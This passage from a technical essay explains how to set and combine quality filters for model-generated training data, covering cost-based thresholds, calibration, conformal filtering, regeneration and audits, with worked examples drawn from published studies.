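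Temperature scaling never changes the ranking of the texts, so it can't make a filter better at telling good texts from bad ones. It also leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5, so a filter with that threshold would keep the same texts as before. It helps the developer work out which probability is acceptable and then find the matching score.

### The cost rule

Suppose that a good text in the dataset has a benefit of *b* and a bad one has a cost of *c*. If a text has a probability *p* of being good, keeping it has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. Discarding it has a value of zero. The developer should therefore keep the text if *pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which is the same as

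*p* > *c*/(*c* + *b*).

If the harm done by a bad text (*c*) equals the benefit of a good one (*b*), the threshold is 0.5. If the harm is three times the benefit, the threshold is 0.75.

Elkan warns that it is easy to count costs and benefits inconsistently. In a well-known set of loan data, refusing a good customer costs 1 and refusing a bad one costs 0, although the bank has the same cash after either refusal. Discarding a text likewise leaves the dataset unchanged whether the text was good or bad, so both should count as zero. The formula already includes the lost benefit of a good text as *b*.

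For the label filter, suppose that *c* is three times *b*. A developer who applied the threshold of 0.75 to the original scores would keep the 30 messages that scored between 0.8 and 0.9. But 8 of them have the wrong label, so keeping all 30 loses 24*b* and gains only 22*b*. After temperature scaling, a probability of 0.75 corresponds to an original score of 0.84, so the filter would discard the messages that scored below that. The table is too imprecise to determine the exact threshold, because this row has only 30 messages and the true share correct could easily be 60% or 85%.

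For the toxicity filter, suppose one toxic message does as much harm as 19 clean ones do good. The threshold is then 19/20, so the filter should keep a message only if it is at least 95% likely to be clean. Toxicity detectors give the probability that a message is toxic, so the developer should discard messages that score above 0.05.

This doesn't mean that the developer should set the detector to 0.05. If half of the texts used to calibrate the detector were toxic, as with Perspective, its scores are far too high for a batch in which toxicity is rare. Elkan derives a correction for this, which is simplest to write in odds. If the share of toxic texts was π₀ in the calibration data and is π in the new batch, then

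new odds = old odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π₀/(1 − π₀)].

With π₀ at 50% and π at 1%, the odds shrink by a factor of 99. A message with a score of 0.5 is then only 1% likely to be toxic, and the probability reaches 5% at a score of about 0.84. The same weighting of the two kinds of error therefore gives a threshold of 0.05 on the adjusted probability and about 0.84 on the original score.

The correction assumes that the new batch differs from the calibration data only in its proportions of toxic and clean texts. This is doubtful for generated text. If the generator's insults are milder than those in online comments, they will have lower scores, and a threshold of 0.84 will let too many of them through.

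The hardest part is deciding on *b* and *c*. The benefit of a text is what the dataset would lose without it. If the generator can write an equivalent one for a fraction of a cent, the benefit is small, which is a reason to filter strictly. The benefit is larger for a message about a group that the generator often refuses to write about, or for a kind of praise that the dataset lacks. The cost can also vary from case to case, as in Elkan's example of a credit card company, which loses the amount of the payment when it approves a fraudulent one. A developer can likewise use different thresholds for different kinds of text, but should then check that the label proportions within each group haven't shifted.

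### When the defect is rare

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 texts are toxic, and that a filter catches 90% of the toxic texts but also flags 5% of the clean ones. It catches 90 of the 100 toxic texts and flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of its 585 flags (15%) are right. Of the 9,415 texts that remain, 10 (about 0.1%) are toxic.

The same filter gives very different results if the base rate changes:

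| Toxic before filtering | Texts flagged | Flags that are right | Toxic after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | about 509 | 2% | 0.01% |

A filter can be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong. With a base rate of 1%, it discards 5.5 clean texts for every toxic one, so it helps overall if a toxic text does more than 5.5 times as much harm as a clean one does good. With a base rate of 0.1%, the harm would have to be about 55 times the good. A person or a slower LLM judge could also read the 585 texts flagged at the 1% base rate and restore the clean ones, which is much less work than reading all 10,000.

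The filter's error rates are also hard to measure when defects are rare. If 1% of texts are toxic, a random sample of 500 would contain about five toxic texts, too few to tell whether the filter catches 90% of toxic texts or 70%. The developer can instead label more of the high-scoring texts, including those just below the threshold, and weight each score range by its share of the whole batch.

### Methods in use

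The cost rule requires calibrated scores and a view about costs, and many projects have neither. Elkan notes that some classifiers put texts in roughly the right order although their probabilities are much too extreme, and recommends finding the threshold by experiment in such cases. Published projects use several methods:

| Method | What the developer decides | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Target precision | The largest acceptable share of bad texts in the retained set | The filter may keep very little |
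| Best *k* per class | How many texts to keep in each class | Bad texts fill the quota if there are too few good ones |
| Fixed percentile | What share to discard | The filter discards good texts if few are bad |
| Learned threshold | Which human decisions to imitate | The threshold fits the quirks of a small sample |
| Trial training | Which thresholds to try | Each one requires a training run |

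**Target precision.** Precision is the share of retained texts that are good. People label a sample, and the developer looks for a threshold above which few enough of the labelled texts are bad. A low error rate in a small sample may be luck, so the method in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) uses an upper confidence bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. In the reliability table, 8% of the messages scoring at least 0.9 had the wrong label, but the 95% upper bound is almost 11%. A developer who wants at most 10% errors would need a higher threshold or a larger sample. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the retained texts are bad, someone would have to check about 300 of them and find no errors.

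Many checks are smaller than this. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) compared two people's judgments of 50 examples from each dataset with those of an LLM filter. Both annotators accepted at least 88% of the examples the filter kept, and the filter was generally stricter than they were. But even if the filter had kept all 50, a result of 88% would be compatible with a true precision from about 76% to 95%.

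The need to keep enough data also limits how high a threshold can be. *AutoMalDesc* chose a 90% confidence threshold for its generated labels after weighing accuracy against data loss. That threshold kept at least 86% of the labels, while higher ones lost up to about 35% of the samples.

**Best *k* per class.** LAMBADA ranks the sentences in each class by score and keeps the top ones. This gives the developer a dataset of the planned size and balance, and it works even if the scores aren't calibrated. But if the generator writes 1,000 negative messages, only 700 of them have the right label, and the developer keeps the best 800, at least 100 of those will be mislabeled, however good the filter is.

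**Fixed percentile.** *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) discards the most uncertain 30% of its generated texts. The researchers swapped the gendered words in news commentary and had Llama 3 8B rewrite the results with more context. The texts were meant to reduce gender bias in smaller models such as BERT and GPT-2, so the researchers used semantic entropy to measure how uncertain each small model was about every text. They sampled several rephrasings, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how widely the model's probability was spread over the different meanings.

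They also tried discarding 20% and 40%, and concluded that 20% left too many confusing texts and that 40% could remove useful variety. However, 30% wasn't best on every measure, and they recommend finer tuning. They compared the three percentages on the same bias benchmarks used for their main results, which may make 30% look better than it would on new data. They also warn that the filter may remove valuable complex texts.

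A percentile threshold discards the same share of texts however many are bad. Discarding 30% of the 10,000 workplace messages removes 3,000. If 1,500 messages have the wrong label, at least 1,500 of those discarded are correctly labelled. If a better generator mislabels only 200, at least 2,800 of those discarded are correctly labelled.

With a percentile, the developer knows in advance how much data will remain, which is useful when many scores are nearly the same. In *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026), which removes unhelpful tokens from training texts, a slight increase in one threshold removed over 70% of the tokens. The researchers then varied the percentage removed instead. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) also sets its filters as percentages, which differ between datasets and generators. One filter keeps the texts least similar to the private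 records they came from, because a close copy could reveal private information.

A threshold can be learned from human labels. In *SocialCounterfactuals*, Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) generated sets of similar pictures, such as 12 of a construction worker covering six races and two genders. CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a description, checked whether each person's race and gender were recognisable. To decide how many pictures in a set had to pass, the researchers labelled 100 sets by hand for each pair of characteristics and chose the thresholds that best reproduced their own decisions.

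In sets of 12 pictures that varied race and gender, the filter required gender to be recognisable in all 12 but race in only 9. In sets of 30 that varied race and physical characteristics, such as age or tattoos, it required race to be recognisable in 13. The best threshold for race fell from 75% of the pictures to 43% when the other attribute changed. Among the race and gender sets, the filter removed 39% and raised the share of accurate pictures from 90.8% to 97.5%. An earlier filter in the same pipeline used a fixed similarity threshold of 0.2, and across the whole project it reduced 312,000 sets to 21,359.

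**Trial training.** The most direct method is to train a model on the data retained at each threshold and compare the results. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a collection of web text in many languages, did this for a filter that checks whether a page is in the right language, training each model on 30 billion tokens. The best threshold differed between languages, so the researchers devised a formula based on the mean and spread of each language's scores. The formula gave a threshold in the best range for every language tested except Chinese and Hindi. Trial runs take much less compute for a small classifier like the one for workplace messages, but the differences between thresholds may be smaller than the random variation between runs.

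### Conformal filtering

A single threshold can be too strict for some texts and too lenient for others. *Filtering with Confidence* (Wu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use a labelled sample to limit how often a procedure fails. The method is for generators that write several new texts from each real text, called the input. It needs two scores, an easily computed one for every generated text and a trusted one for a small sample.

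1. The developer defines a bad text, for example as one with a trusted score below 0.5.
2. The developer sets a tolerance, which is the number of bad texts allowed per input, and an error level, which is how often the filter may exceed that number.
3. Both scorers rate all the texts generated from a random sample of inputs, called the calibration set.
4. For each input in the calibration set, a program finds the lowest cut-off on the cheap score that lets through no more bad texts than the tolerance allows.
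5. The program uses these cut-offs to set one for every other input, for which only the cheap scores are available.

Suppose that one input in the calibration set has these five generated texts:

| Text | Cheap score | Trusted score | Bad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | No |
| B | 0.85 | 0.30 | Yes |
| C | 0.80 | 0.70 | No |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes |
| E | 0.40 | 0.80 | No |

With a tolerance of zero, the cut-off must be just above 0.85 to exclude B, which leaves only A. With a tolerance of one, the cut-off can drop to just above 0.60, which keeps A, B and C.

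In the simplest version of step 5, all new inputs share one cut-off. With 100 calibration inputs and an error level of 10%, the program sorts those inputs' cut-offs from lowest to highest and uses the 91st. The cut-off that a new input from the same source would need is equally likely to have any rank among all 101, so the chance that the chosen cut-off is high enough is at least 91/101, or just over 90%.

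Wu and colleagues instead calculate a separate cut-off for each new input, giving more weight to similar inputs in the calibration set. For example, if the low-compute scorer often overrates texts about vague symptoms, a new text about vague symptoms gets a stricter cut-off.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 853 short descriptions of symptoms, each labelled with one of 22 diagnoses. GPT-4.1 nano wrote five more sentences for each description, and each of these 4,265 sentences became a new training example with the same diagnosis. The researchers used a high temperature, which makes the generator's writing more random, to get varied sentences. (This setting is unrelated to temperature scaling.) Gemini 2.5 Flash provided the cheap scores, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro provided the trusted scores for 100 of the descriptions. A trusted score of 0.5 had a clear meaning because the researchers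 told the judge in its prompt that any text scoring 0.5 or less should be dropped.

The error level was 10%. The paper gives the tolerance as zero, but its formula for this experiment allows one bad sentence per description. The researchers then trained a small classifier 20 times with each method. They repeated the experiment with research abstracts and emotional tweets. Across the three tasks, conformal filtering raised precision, recall and F1 by up to 3 percentage points over using no generated text, and did better than a fixed threshold of 0.5 on the low-compute score. Unfiltered sentences helped with the diagnoses but not with the other two tasks.

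The paper's headline gain of up to 40 points in F1 comes from medical tables, not text. F1 for detecting thyroid disease rose from 0.139 without generated data to 0.542 with generated data and conformal filtering. Unfiltered generated data had already raised it to 0.495, so the filter added only about 5 of the 40 points.

Stricter settings didn't always produce better classifiers. A tolerance of one worked better than zero for the abstracts and tweets, probably because zero left too little new text. A tolerance of one and a quality level of 0.3 instead of 0.5 worked best for the diagnoses. The method helped little when the generator's temperature was low, because the sentences were too similar for filtering to make much difference.

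A test on pictures of foxes and toucans suggests that separate cut-offs work better than a single one. Accuracy was 78.6% without generated pictures, 76.3% with one conformal cut-off for all inputs, and 82.3% with separate cut-offs. These are averages of only five runs, and the results varied considerably.

**What the guarantee needs.** The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The calibration set and the new inputs have to come from the same source and go through the same generator. A random sample of the inputs satisfies this, but a sample from last month's project may not.
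- Keeping more texts must never reduce the measured harm, and keeping none must count as no harm. A count of bad texts meets both conditions, but a percentage of bad texts doesn't, because adding good texts lowers it.
- The trusted score has to be right. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly approves a sentence, the method counts it as good. Two models from the same family may well share some mistakes, so human labels would be safer.

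The guarantee for separate cut-offs is also only approximate. No method can guarantee an exact error level for every individual input without further assumptions about the data. The size of the gap can be estimated, however.

Even if all the conditions hold, an error level of 10% means that about 85 of 853 descriptions could have more bad sentences than the tolerance allows. The guarantee also doesn't limit the share of bad texts in the dataset. If the filter keeps two sentences for a description and the tolerance is one, half of them can be bad. A filter that discarded everything would satisfy the guarantee, so the developer still has to check how many good texts remain.

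### Why thresholds expire

Calibration depends on the texts as well as the detector. If the generator, the prompt or the detector changes, the developer has to choose the threshold again, because the same score can correspond to a different probability.

Suppose a better generator reduces the share of workplace messages with the wrong label from 15% to 5%. In the reliability table, 73% of the messages scoring between 0.8 and 0.9 had the right label. Elkan's correction raises this to about 90% for messages from the new generator. A filter that requires a 0.75 probability that the label is right should now keep messages in this range, but with the old threshold it would still discard some. The correction may be wrong, because the new generator's remaining mistakes could be subtler and score higher.

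A change of prompt can have the opposite effect. If the developer starts requesting informal messages, the classifier may give correct ones lower scores because they differ from its training data. Detectors also change, sometimes without notice, as Perspective's did. Rewording an LLM judge's instructions can change its decisions too.

Afrin and Shihab tested what happens when a developer adjusts a judge's scores on one task and then uses the adjustment on another. Eight small open models judged answers in eight areas, including school maths, summarisation and programming. The researchers compared temperature scaling with Platt scaling, which also adds a constant to the log-odds and so can move a score across 0.5. This table shows how often each adjustment made the scores less accurate than leaving them alone, in 448 combinations of judge, old task and new task:

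| Adjustment | Labels used to fit it | Made the scores worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old task | 13% |
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old task | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | 12% |

Platt scaling probably transferred badly because its constant depends partly on how often answers were right on the old task. Transferring it also caused problems with better judges. With four newer models of seven to nine billion parameters, it made the scores worse in 55% of cases, because their original scores were already more accurate. It also made scores worse on average with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only leading model in the study.

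These errors matter most when the threshold stays fixed. With a threshold of 0.5, the judges accepted 74% of the answers before adjustment and 37% after Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks. The average penalty for their decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728 on the study's scale.

Afrin and Shihab show that checking whether the share of good texts has changed isn't enough to detect such problems. Suppose that in each of two batches, half the texts score 0.25, half score 0.75, and half of all texts are good. If 75% of the high-scoring texts are good in the first batch but only 25% in the second, a threshold of 0.5 would keep mostly good texts from the first and mostly bad ones from the second. In their experiments, the change in the share of correct answers was only weakly related to whether Platt scaling helped, and the relationship almost disappeared when a different model wrote the answers.

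No method can solve this using only the scores of the new texts. If either 25% or 75% of the texts with a certain score could be good, any estimate will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of the two cases. People therefore have to label some new texts after every change.

Sixteen labels were enough to improve most judges' scores in this study, but the answers were often wrong, so even a small sample usually contained both right and wrong ones. If 1% of the texts are toxic, a random sample of 16 has an 85% chance of containing no toxic text. For a rare defect, the developer needs a much larger sample or has to label texts chosen for their high scores.

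## What happens when several filters are combined?

A workplace message enters the training set only if it passes all five filters. Each filter removes some good messages along with some bad ones, so together they can discard a large share of the good data.

### Which filter should run first?

Developers usually run filters in order of how much compute they need, starting with the format filter, which needs very little. The pipeline in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) filters generated questions about Korean public data in three stages. Fixed rules remove malformed questions, near-duplicates and questions whose answer keeps changing. LLM judges then remove questions that a program couldn't grade or that give away their own answer. In the last stage, which uses the most compute, a model solves every remaining question again to check the stored answer.

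A short calculation shows when this order saves money. Suppose filter A costs *c*ᴀ per text and keeps a share *r*ᴀ of the texts, filter B has the corresponding values *c*ʙ and *r*ʙ, and their decisions are independent. Running A first costs *c*ᴀ + *r*ᴀ*c*ʙ per text, and running B first costs *c*ʙ + *r*ʙ*c*ᴀ. A should therefore go first if

*c*ᴀ/(1 − *r*ᴀ) < *c*ʙ/(1 − *r*ʙ),

which means that it costs less per discarded text. If a toxicity classifier costs 1 unit and discards 2% of messages, it costs 50 units per discarded message. A label judge that costs 20 units and discards 15% costs 133. The classifier should go first, but this only lowers the total from 20.85 to 20.60 units per message. A format rule that costs almost nothing and discards 20% saves far more, because it cuts the judge's bill by a fifth.

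If every filter always gives the same text the same verdict, the order of the filters affects only how much computation the filtering takes. The order also affects the result if a verdict depends on which other texts remain, or if a step changes the text.

Quotas are a common case in which the order of the filters changes the result. Suppose a developer wants the 500 positive messages with the highest label scores out of 1,000, and 10% of messages fail the toxicity filter regardless of label score. Selecting the top 500 first and then checking toxicity leaves about 450 messages. Checking toxicity first leaves 500, including some with lower label scores than the original top 500.

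Filters that keep a fixed percentage can produce completely different datasets. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* follows its filter against close copies of private records with one that keeps the texts a language model finds least probable. Suppose each filter keeps half of these four texts:

| Text | Similarity to the private record | Improbability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 2.5 |
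| C | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| D | 0.7 | 3.0 |

If the similarity filter runs first, it keeps A and B, and the other filter then keeps only B. In the reverse order, the other filter keeps C and D, and the similarity filter then keeps only C.

If a duplicate filter keeps the first of two similar messages and the label filter then rejects that one, the dataset loses both. *ExpGuard*, which generated prompts about finance, medicine and law, avoided this by removing duplicates last. This meant that three LLM judges labelled about 3,000 prompts that the duplicate filter then removed.

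Repairing a text can invalidate checks it has already passed. The last stage of the Korean pipeline replaces the stored answer with a new one if a judge considers the new one correct, and a question that didn't give away the old answer might give away the new one. The library by Bhattacharjee and colleagues has an optional step that tries to recover rejected texts and counts how many it saves. If a similar step removed an insult from a negative workplace message, the message might become neutral, so repaired messages should go through all five filters again.

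### How wrong rejections add up

If five filters each wrongly reject 5% of good messages, and their mistakes are independent, 0.95⁵ or 77% of the good messages remain. Now suppose that each filter wrongly rejects 12% of the good messages about one group, for example because detectors associate its name with abuse. Only 0.88⁵ or 53% of those messages remain. If the developer starts with equal numbers of good messages about this group and another, the balance shifts with every filter:

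| Filters | Good messages kept at 5% per filter | Good messages kept at 12% per filter | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 88% | 52 to 48 |
| 2 | 90% | 77% | 54 to 46 |
| 3 | 86% | 68% | 56 to 44 |
| 4 | 81% | 60% | 58 to 42 |
| 5 | 77% | 53% | 59 to 41 |

The generator would have to write roughly 1,290 good messages about the first group and 1,895 about the second to end up with 1,000 about each. This restores the numbers but not the kinds of message that the filters removed. If the filters mostly reject informal messages about the second group, the 1,000 that remain will be unusually formal.

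Each filter checks for a different defect, so usually only one of the five can catch a message with the wrong label. But any of the five can wrongly reject a good message.

In the earlier case, the generator meets each of the five requirements 98% of the time, so about 960 of the 10,000 workplace messages have a defect. If each filter catches 80% of the messages with its target defect and wrongly rejects 5% of those without it, about 7,150 messages remain, of which about 150 are bad. The share of bad messages falls from 9.6% to 2.1%, but the filters discard more than 2,000 good messages to remove about 800 bad ones.

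### When filters make the same mistakes

The 77% and 53% assume independent mistakes. Without that assumption, the result can fall anywhere between two extremes:

| Wrong rejections | Good messages kept at 5% per filter | Good messages kept at 12% per filter | Resulting split |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five filters reject the same messages | 95% | 88% | 52 to 48 |
| Independent | 77% | 53% | 59 to 41 |
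| No two filters reject the same message | 75% | 40% | 65 to 35 |

Real filters probably fall between the first two rows, because the same feature of a text can cause errors in several of them. For example, a group's name can raise both the toxicity and stereotype scores. When errors overlap, the filters remove fewer good messages overall, but the ones they remove are concentrated in a few kinds, such as complaints that quote an insult to condemn it.

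Kohli's nine judges tended to make mistakes on the same items. All nine were right on 290 of the 1,000 main test items, whereas their individual error rates predict about 29 if mistakes were independent. All nine were wrong on 51, where independence predicts fewer than one. If every item had been correctly labeled, a filter that required all nine judges to approve would therefore have kept 290 items. It would keep a larger share of an ordinary dataset, because the test deliberately included many items that people disagree about.

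Developers sometimes use several judges to look for the same defect and let the majority decide. (Voting makes no sense between filters for different defects, since a friendly tone doesn't make up for a wrong label.) Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested this with eight LLM judges that accepted or rejected a model's answers to maths and science problems. Each vote came from a judge chosen at random:

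| | Share accepted with one vote | Share accepted with nine votes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong maths answers | 50.7% | 53.4% |
| Correct maths answers | 93.1% | 95.5% |

The extra votes made the accepted maths answers slightly less reliable, because acceptance rose by 5.2% for wrong answers and 2.6% for correct ones. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. On the science questions, nine votes accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. A developer therefore has to measure both rates on labelled texts before adding more votes.

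Adding a second copy of a judge is unlikely to help much. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for errors from different models.

### Generating again until a text passes

If a message fails a filter, the developer can have the generator try again. Suppose the generator writes a good text with probability *g*, and the filter keeps a share *k* of good texts and a share *f* of bad ones. Each attempt then passes with probability

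*s* = *gk* + (1 − *g*)*f*.

Iyengar shows that the chance of having accepted a good text after up to *N* attempts is

(*gk*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)*ᴺ*).

Only the second factor depends on *N*, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. For the label filter in the earlier example, *g* is 0.85, *k* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.3, so *s* is 0.81. One attempt fills 81% of the requests and three attempts fill over 99%, but in both cases 5.6% of the accepted messages have the wrong label.

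This assumes that all requests are equally difficult. If some are harder, repeated attempts make the dataset worse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are difficult, for example because they specify a negative message about a religious group without an insult. The generator gets 90% of its attempts right on the easy requests but only 10% on the difficult ones, and the filter is the same as before:

| | Easy requests | Difficult requests | Total |
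|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Accepted after one attempt | 756 | 36 | 792 |
| Bad messages among these | 27 | 27 | 54 (6.8%) |
| Accepted after unlimited attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Bad messages among these | 32 | 75 | 107 (10.7%) |

Most of the difficult requests end up without a message that passes the filters if each gets only one attempt. If attempts are unlimited, all the difficult requests eventually get a passing message, but three-quarters of those messages are bad.

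Bad messages pass a filter when it can't detect their defects. Suppose that for a certain request, 40% of attempts are acceptable, 40% contain an open insult and 20% are hostile without any rude words. If the toxicity filter catches only the open insults, a third of the messages it accepts will be hostile. Replacing every rejected insult also increases the number of hostile messages in the dataset, because some of the replacements will be hostile.

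Most of the experimental evidence comes from programming and maths, where a stricter check can reveal which accepted answers are wrong. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then ran a much larger set of tests on it. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. The models solved the easy tasks within a few tries, so later acceptances came mostly from hard tasks. The increase was steep for Llama 3.1 70B but gradual for the Code Llama models.

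Stroebl and colleagues also calculated that if a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if the attempts were free. The wrong programs that passed also followed style and naming instructions less well than the correct ones, although the tests didn't check for this. The researchers expect the same problem in training data that developers select by repeated attempts, but they did not train any models to test this.

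*Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found a gap between the accuracy measured by a program and by people, and the gap persisted no matter how many solutions the model generated. The program also wrongly accepted solutions more often on harder problems.

In Iyengar's data, the easy cases run out quickly. On average, Llama 3 8B solved a maths problem in 27% of attempts. If all 128 problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 96% of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

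A better generator makes fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can be harder to catch. In Iyengar's comparison of 17 models, the basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna 7B, an early open model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is another reason to recheck a filter after changing the generator.

Regeneration can also hide how often a filter rejects texts. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), the generator had up to five attempts at each task, and 1,119 of 1,200 tasks (93%) passed. If all the tasks were equally difficult, this would be consistent with a pass rate of only 42% per attempt. A developer can set a limit of two or three attempts and store the attempt number with each message. Someone can then check the messages accepted on later attempts separately, and use the requests that reached the limit to find where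 the prompt needs work.

### What stage-by-stage counts reveal

Several projects from 2026 report how many texts remained after each stage. Besides *ExpGuard* and *Synthetic Sandbox*, they include *Agent-R²*, which turns real documents into office tasks for AI agents, and *OnePred*, which selects real chatbot conversations for predicting the user's next message.

| Project | Start | Remaining after each stage |
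|---|---|---|
| *ExpGuard* | 26,460 | 25,193 after the judges' vote, 22,182 after removing duplicates |
| *Synthetic Sandbox* | 1,200 | 1,119 and 1,106 after two stages with retries, 912 after a final check |
| *Agent-R²* | About 10,000 | About 7,800 after a check for usable workflows, 4,000 after finding and checking attachments |
| *OnePred*, larger set | 3,199,000 | 148,000 after simple rules, 29,200 after one LLM judge, 21,000 after another |

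The step that removes the most data may have nothing to do with quality. The simple rules in *OnePred* removed 95.4% of the conversations, mainly because the project wanted only English ones. In the later stages, a second judge rejected 28% of the conversations that the first had accepted. The project also cut the ends off conversations that the first judge had rejected, which recovered 6,700 shorter versions.

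In *ExpGuard*, three LLM judges assigned each text to one of 13 categories of harm or to a harmless category, and the filter discarded the text unless at least two judges chose the same category. This removed 2.0% of the finance texts, 3.6% of the law texts and 8.3% of the healthcare texts. The healthcare figure may be higher because medical prompts can fit more than one category of harm. The rule discards a text even if all three judges consider it harmful but choose different categories. A developer who needs only the labels "harmful" and "harmless" could keep such texts.

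We can't tell from counts alone why filters remove more of one kind of text than another. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, the reviewer rejected mostly questions from the two easiest of four levels and passed all 441 questions at the hardest level. The researchers attributed this to repetitive paraphrases among the easy questions. But the reviewer may also have missed mistakes in the hardest questions, which combined several sections of law.

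In one test, the full set of filters in *BhashaKritika* removed 0.47% of the Bengali texts and 15.85% of the Gujarati ones. Some of the Gujarati rejections were correct, because a source article about the government of Telangana could lead the generator to write in Telugu. Other rejections were more doubtful, since English names lowered the fluency scores of some Tamil and Bengali texts, and the word lists for sexual content sometimes flagged harmless uses.

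An uneven loss can also leave some topics with hardly any texts. *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) used a Google medical model to write 120 variations on each of 121 questions, to test for biased medical answers. Filters removed duplicates, contradictions and questions that weren't about health, leaving 3,558 of the 14,520 variations, or about 29 per original question. The researchers then took ten per original question, or all of them if there were fewer, and got 661. Ten for every question would have been 1,210, so at least 55 of the 121 questions must have had fewer than ten variations left. A cap like this limits how many variations each question contributes, but it doesn't add any to the questions that have few.

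None of these counts show whether filters remove more texts about some social groups than others. The closest evidence comes from web text. *Data Caricatures* (2025) examined texts in C4, a public web corpus, that a classifier had marked as African American Language, and found that the language was better represented in the unfiltered part. Some web-corpus filters score texts by their resemblance to Wikipedia, and two such filters would probably reject many of the same informal texts. Generated texts may vary less in style, so the size of the effect could differ.

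### The final audit

For the final audit, people read a random sample of the messages that the pipeline kept and another of those it rejected. These invented results for two groups show why both samples are necessary:

| | About Buddhists | About Poles |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kept | 750 | 550 |
| Bad messages in a sample of 100 kept | 4 | 4 |
| Good messages in a sample of 100 rejected | 40 | 80 |
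| Estimated good messages kept | 720 | 528 |
| Estimated good messages rejected | 100 | 360 |
| Share of good messages rejected | 12% | 41% |

About 89% of the messages about Poles were good, compared with 82% of the messages about Buddhists, but the filters kept a smaller share of the messages about Poles. From the retention rates alone, the generator would seem to have written worse messages about Poles. The filters caused the difference, which can't be seen in the sample of kept messages.

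To find out which filter is responsible, the developer needs a record of every rejection. *When Audit Quality Fails to Predict Downstream Utility* (2026), a project on African languages, publishes a record of every candidate text, kept or rejected, with its scores on each check and the reason for any outright rejection. The developer of the workplace data could keep similar records, count the rejection reasons by group and sentiment, then have people read the rejected messages in any combination that stands out.

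The recorded rejection reasons can be misleading if the pipeline stops at the first failed filter. A message that fails both the format and the toxicity check would then count only as a format failure, and the toxicity filter would seem to reject fewer messages than it would on its own. Running all five filters on a random sample of a few hundred messages avoids this and shows how much their rejections overlap.

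The random samples are still needed if people review only selected texts. *JurEE not Judges* (Nasrabadi, 2024) describes a pipeline for training a chatbot safety filter. A model checked each label, a program measured each text's distance from real examples, and people then reviewed texts that looked inconsistent or uncertain. The aim was for people to see almost every text over several rounds. With fewer rounds, texts that the automatic checks misjudged with high confidence could stay in the data unread.

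Often the sample of kept messages contains no defects at all. This doesn't prove that the dataset has none, but it does limit how many there can be. If a share *p* of the kept messages is bad, the chance of finding no bad ones in a random sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

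For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is why 300 error-free texts give a limit of 1%, as stated earlier. In a dataset of 7,000, 1% would still be 70 bad messages. A single defect in the sample raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 texts.

The limit applies only to defects the reader would notice. If the reader recognises 80% of stereotypes, finding none in 300 messages gives a limit of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. The limit also applies only to the population the sample came from. If the 300 messages are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has only 30, and up to about 10% of the messages about any one group could be bad. To get a limit of 1% for each group, people would have to read 300 messages about each.

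## Does filtering improve the model trained on the data?

Removing bad texts from a dataset doesn't guarantee a better model. Filters remove mislabeled and insulting texts, but they also make the dataset smaller and usually easier. Testing whether filtering helps requires training models on filtered and unfiltered data and comparing them. Most published comparisons involve maths, code or web text, and few involve generated prose.

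### Filtering and model collapse

Models that learn from the unselected output of other models often get worse, a problem called model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good a filter has to be to prevent it. In the simplest version of their theory, a generator labels texts from two equally common classes and gets a share *p* of the labels wrong. A filter keeps a share φ of the correctly labelled texts and a share ψ of the wrongly labelled ones. A simple classifier then learns from an unlimited number of the remaining texts. It reaches the best possible accuracy if *p* is below the breakdown point

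*B* = 1/(1 + ψ/φ).

If *p* is above *B*, the classifier learns the exact opposite of the right labels. This is because the retained set has (1 − *p*)φ correct labels for every *p*ψ wrong ones, so correct labels are the majority only when *p* is below *B*. With unlimited data, even a bare majority of correct labels is enough for the classifier to learn the right ones.

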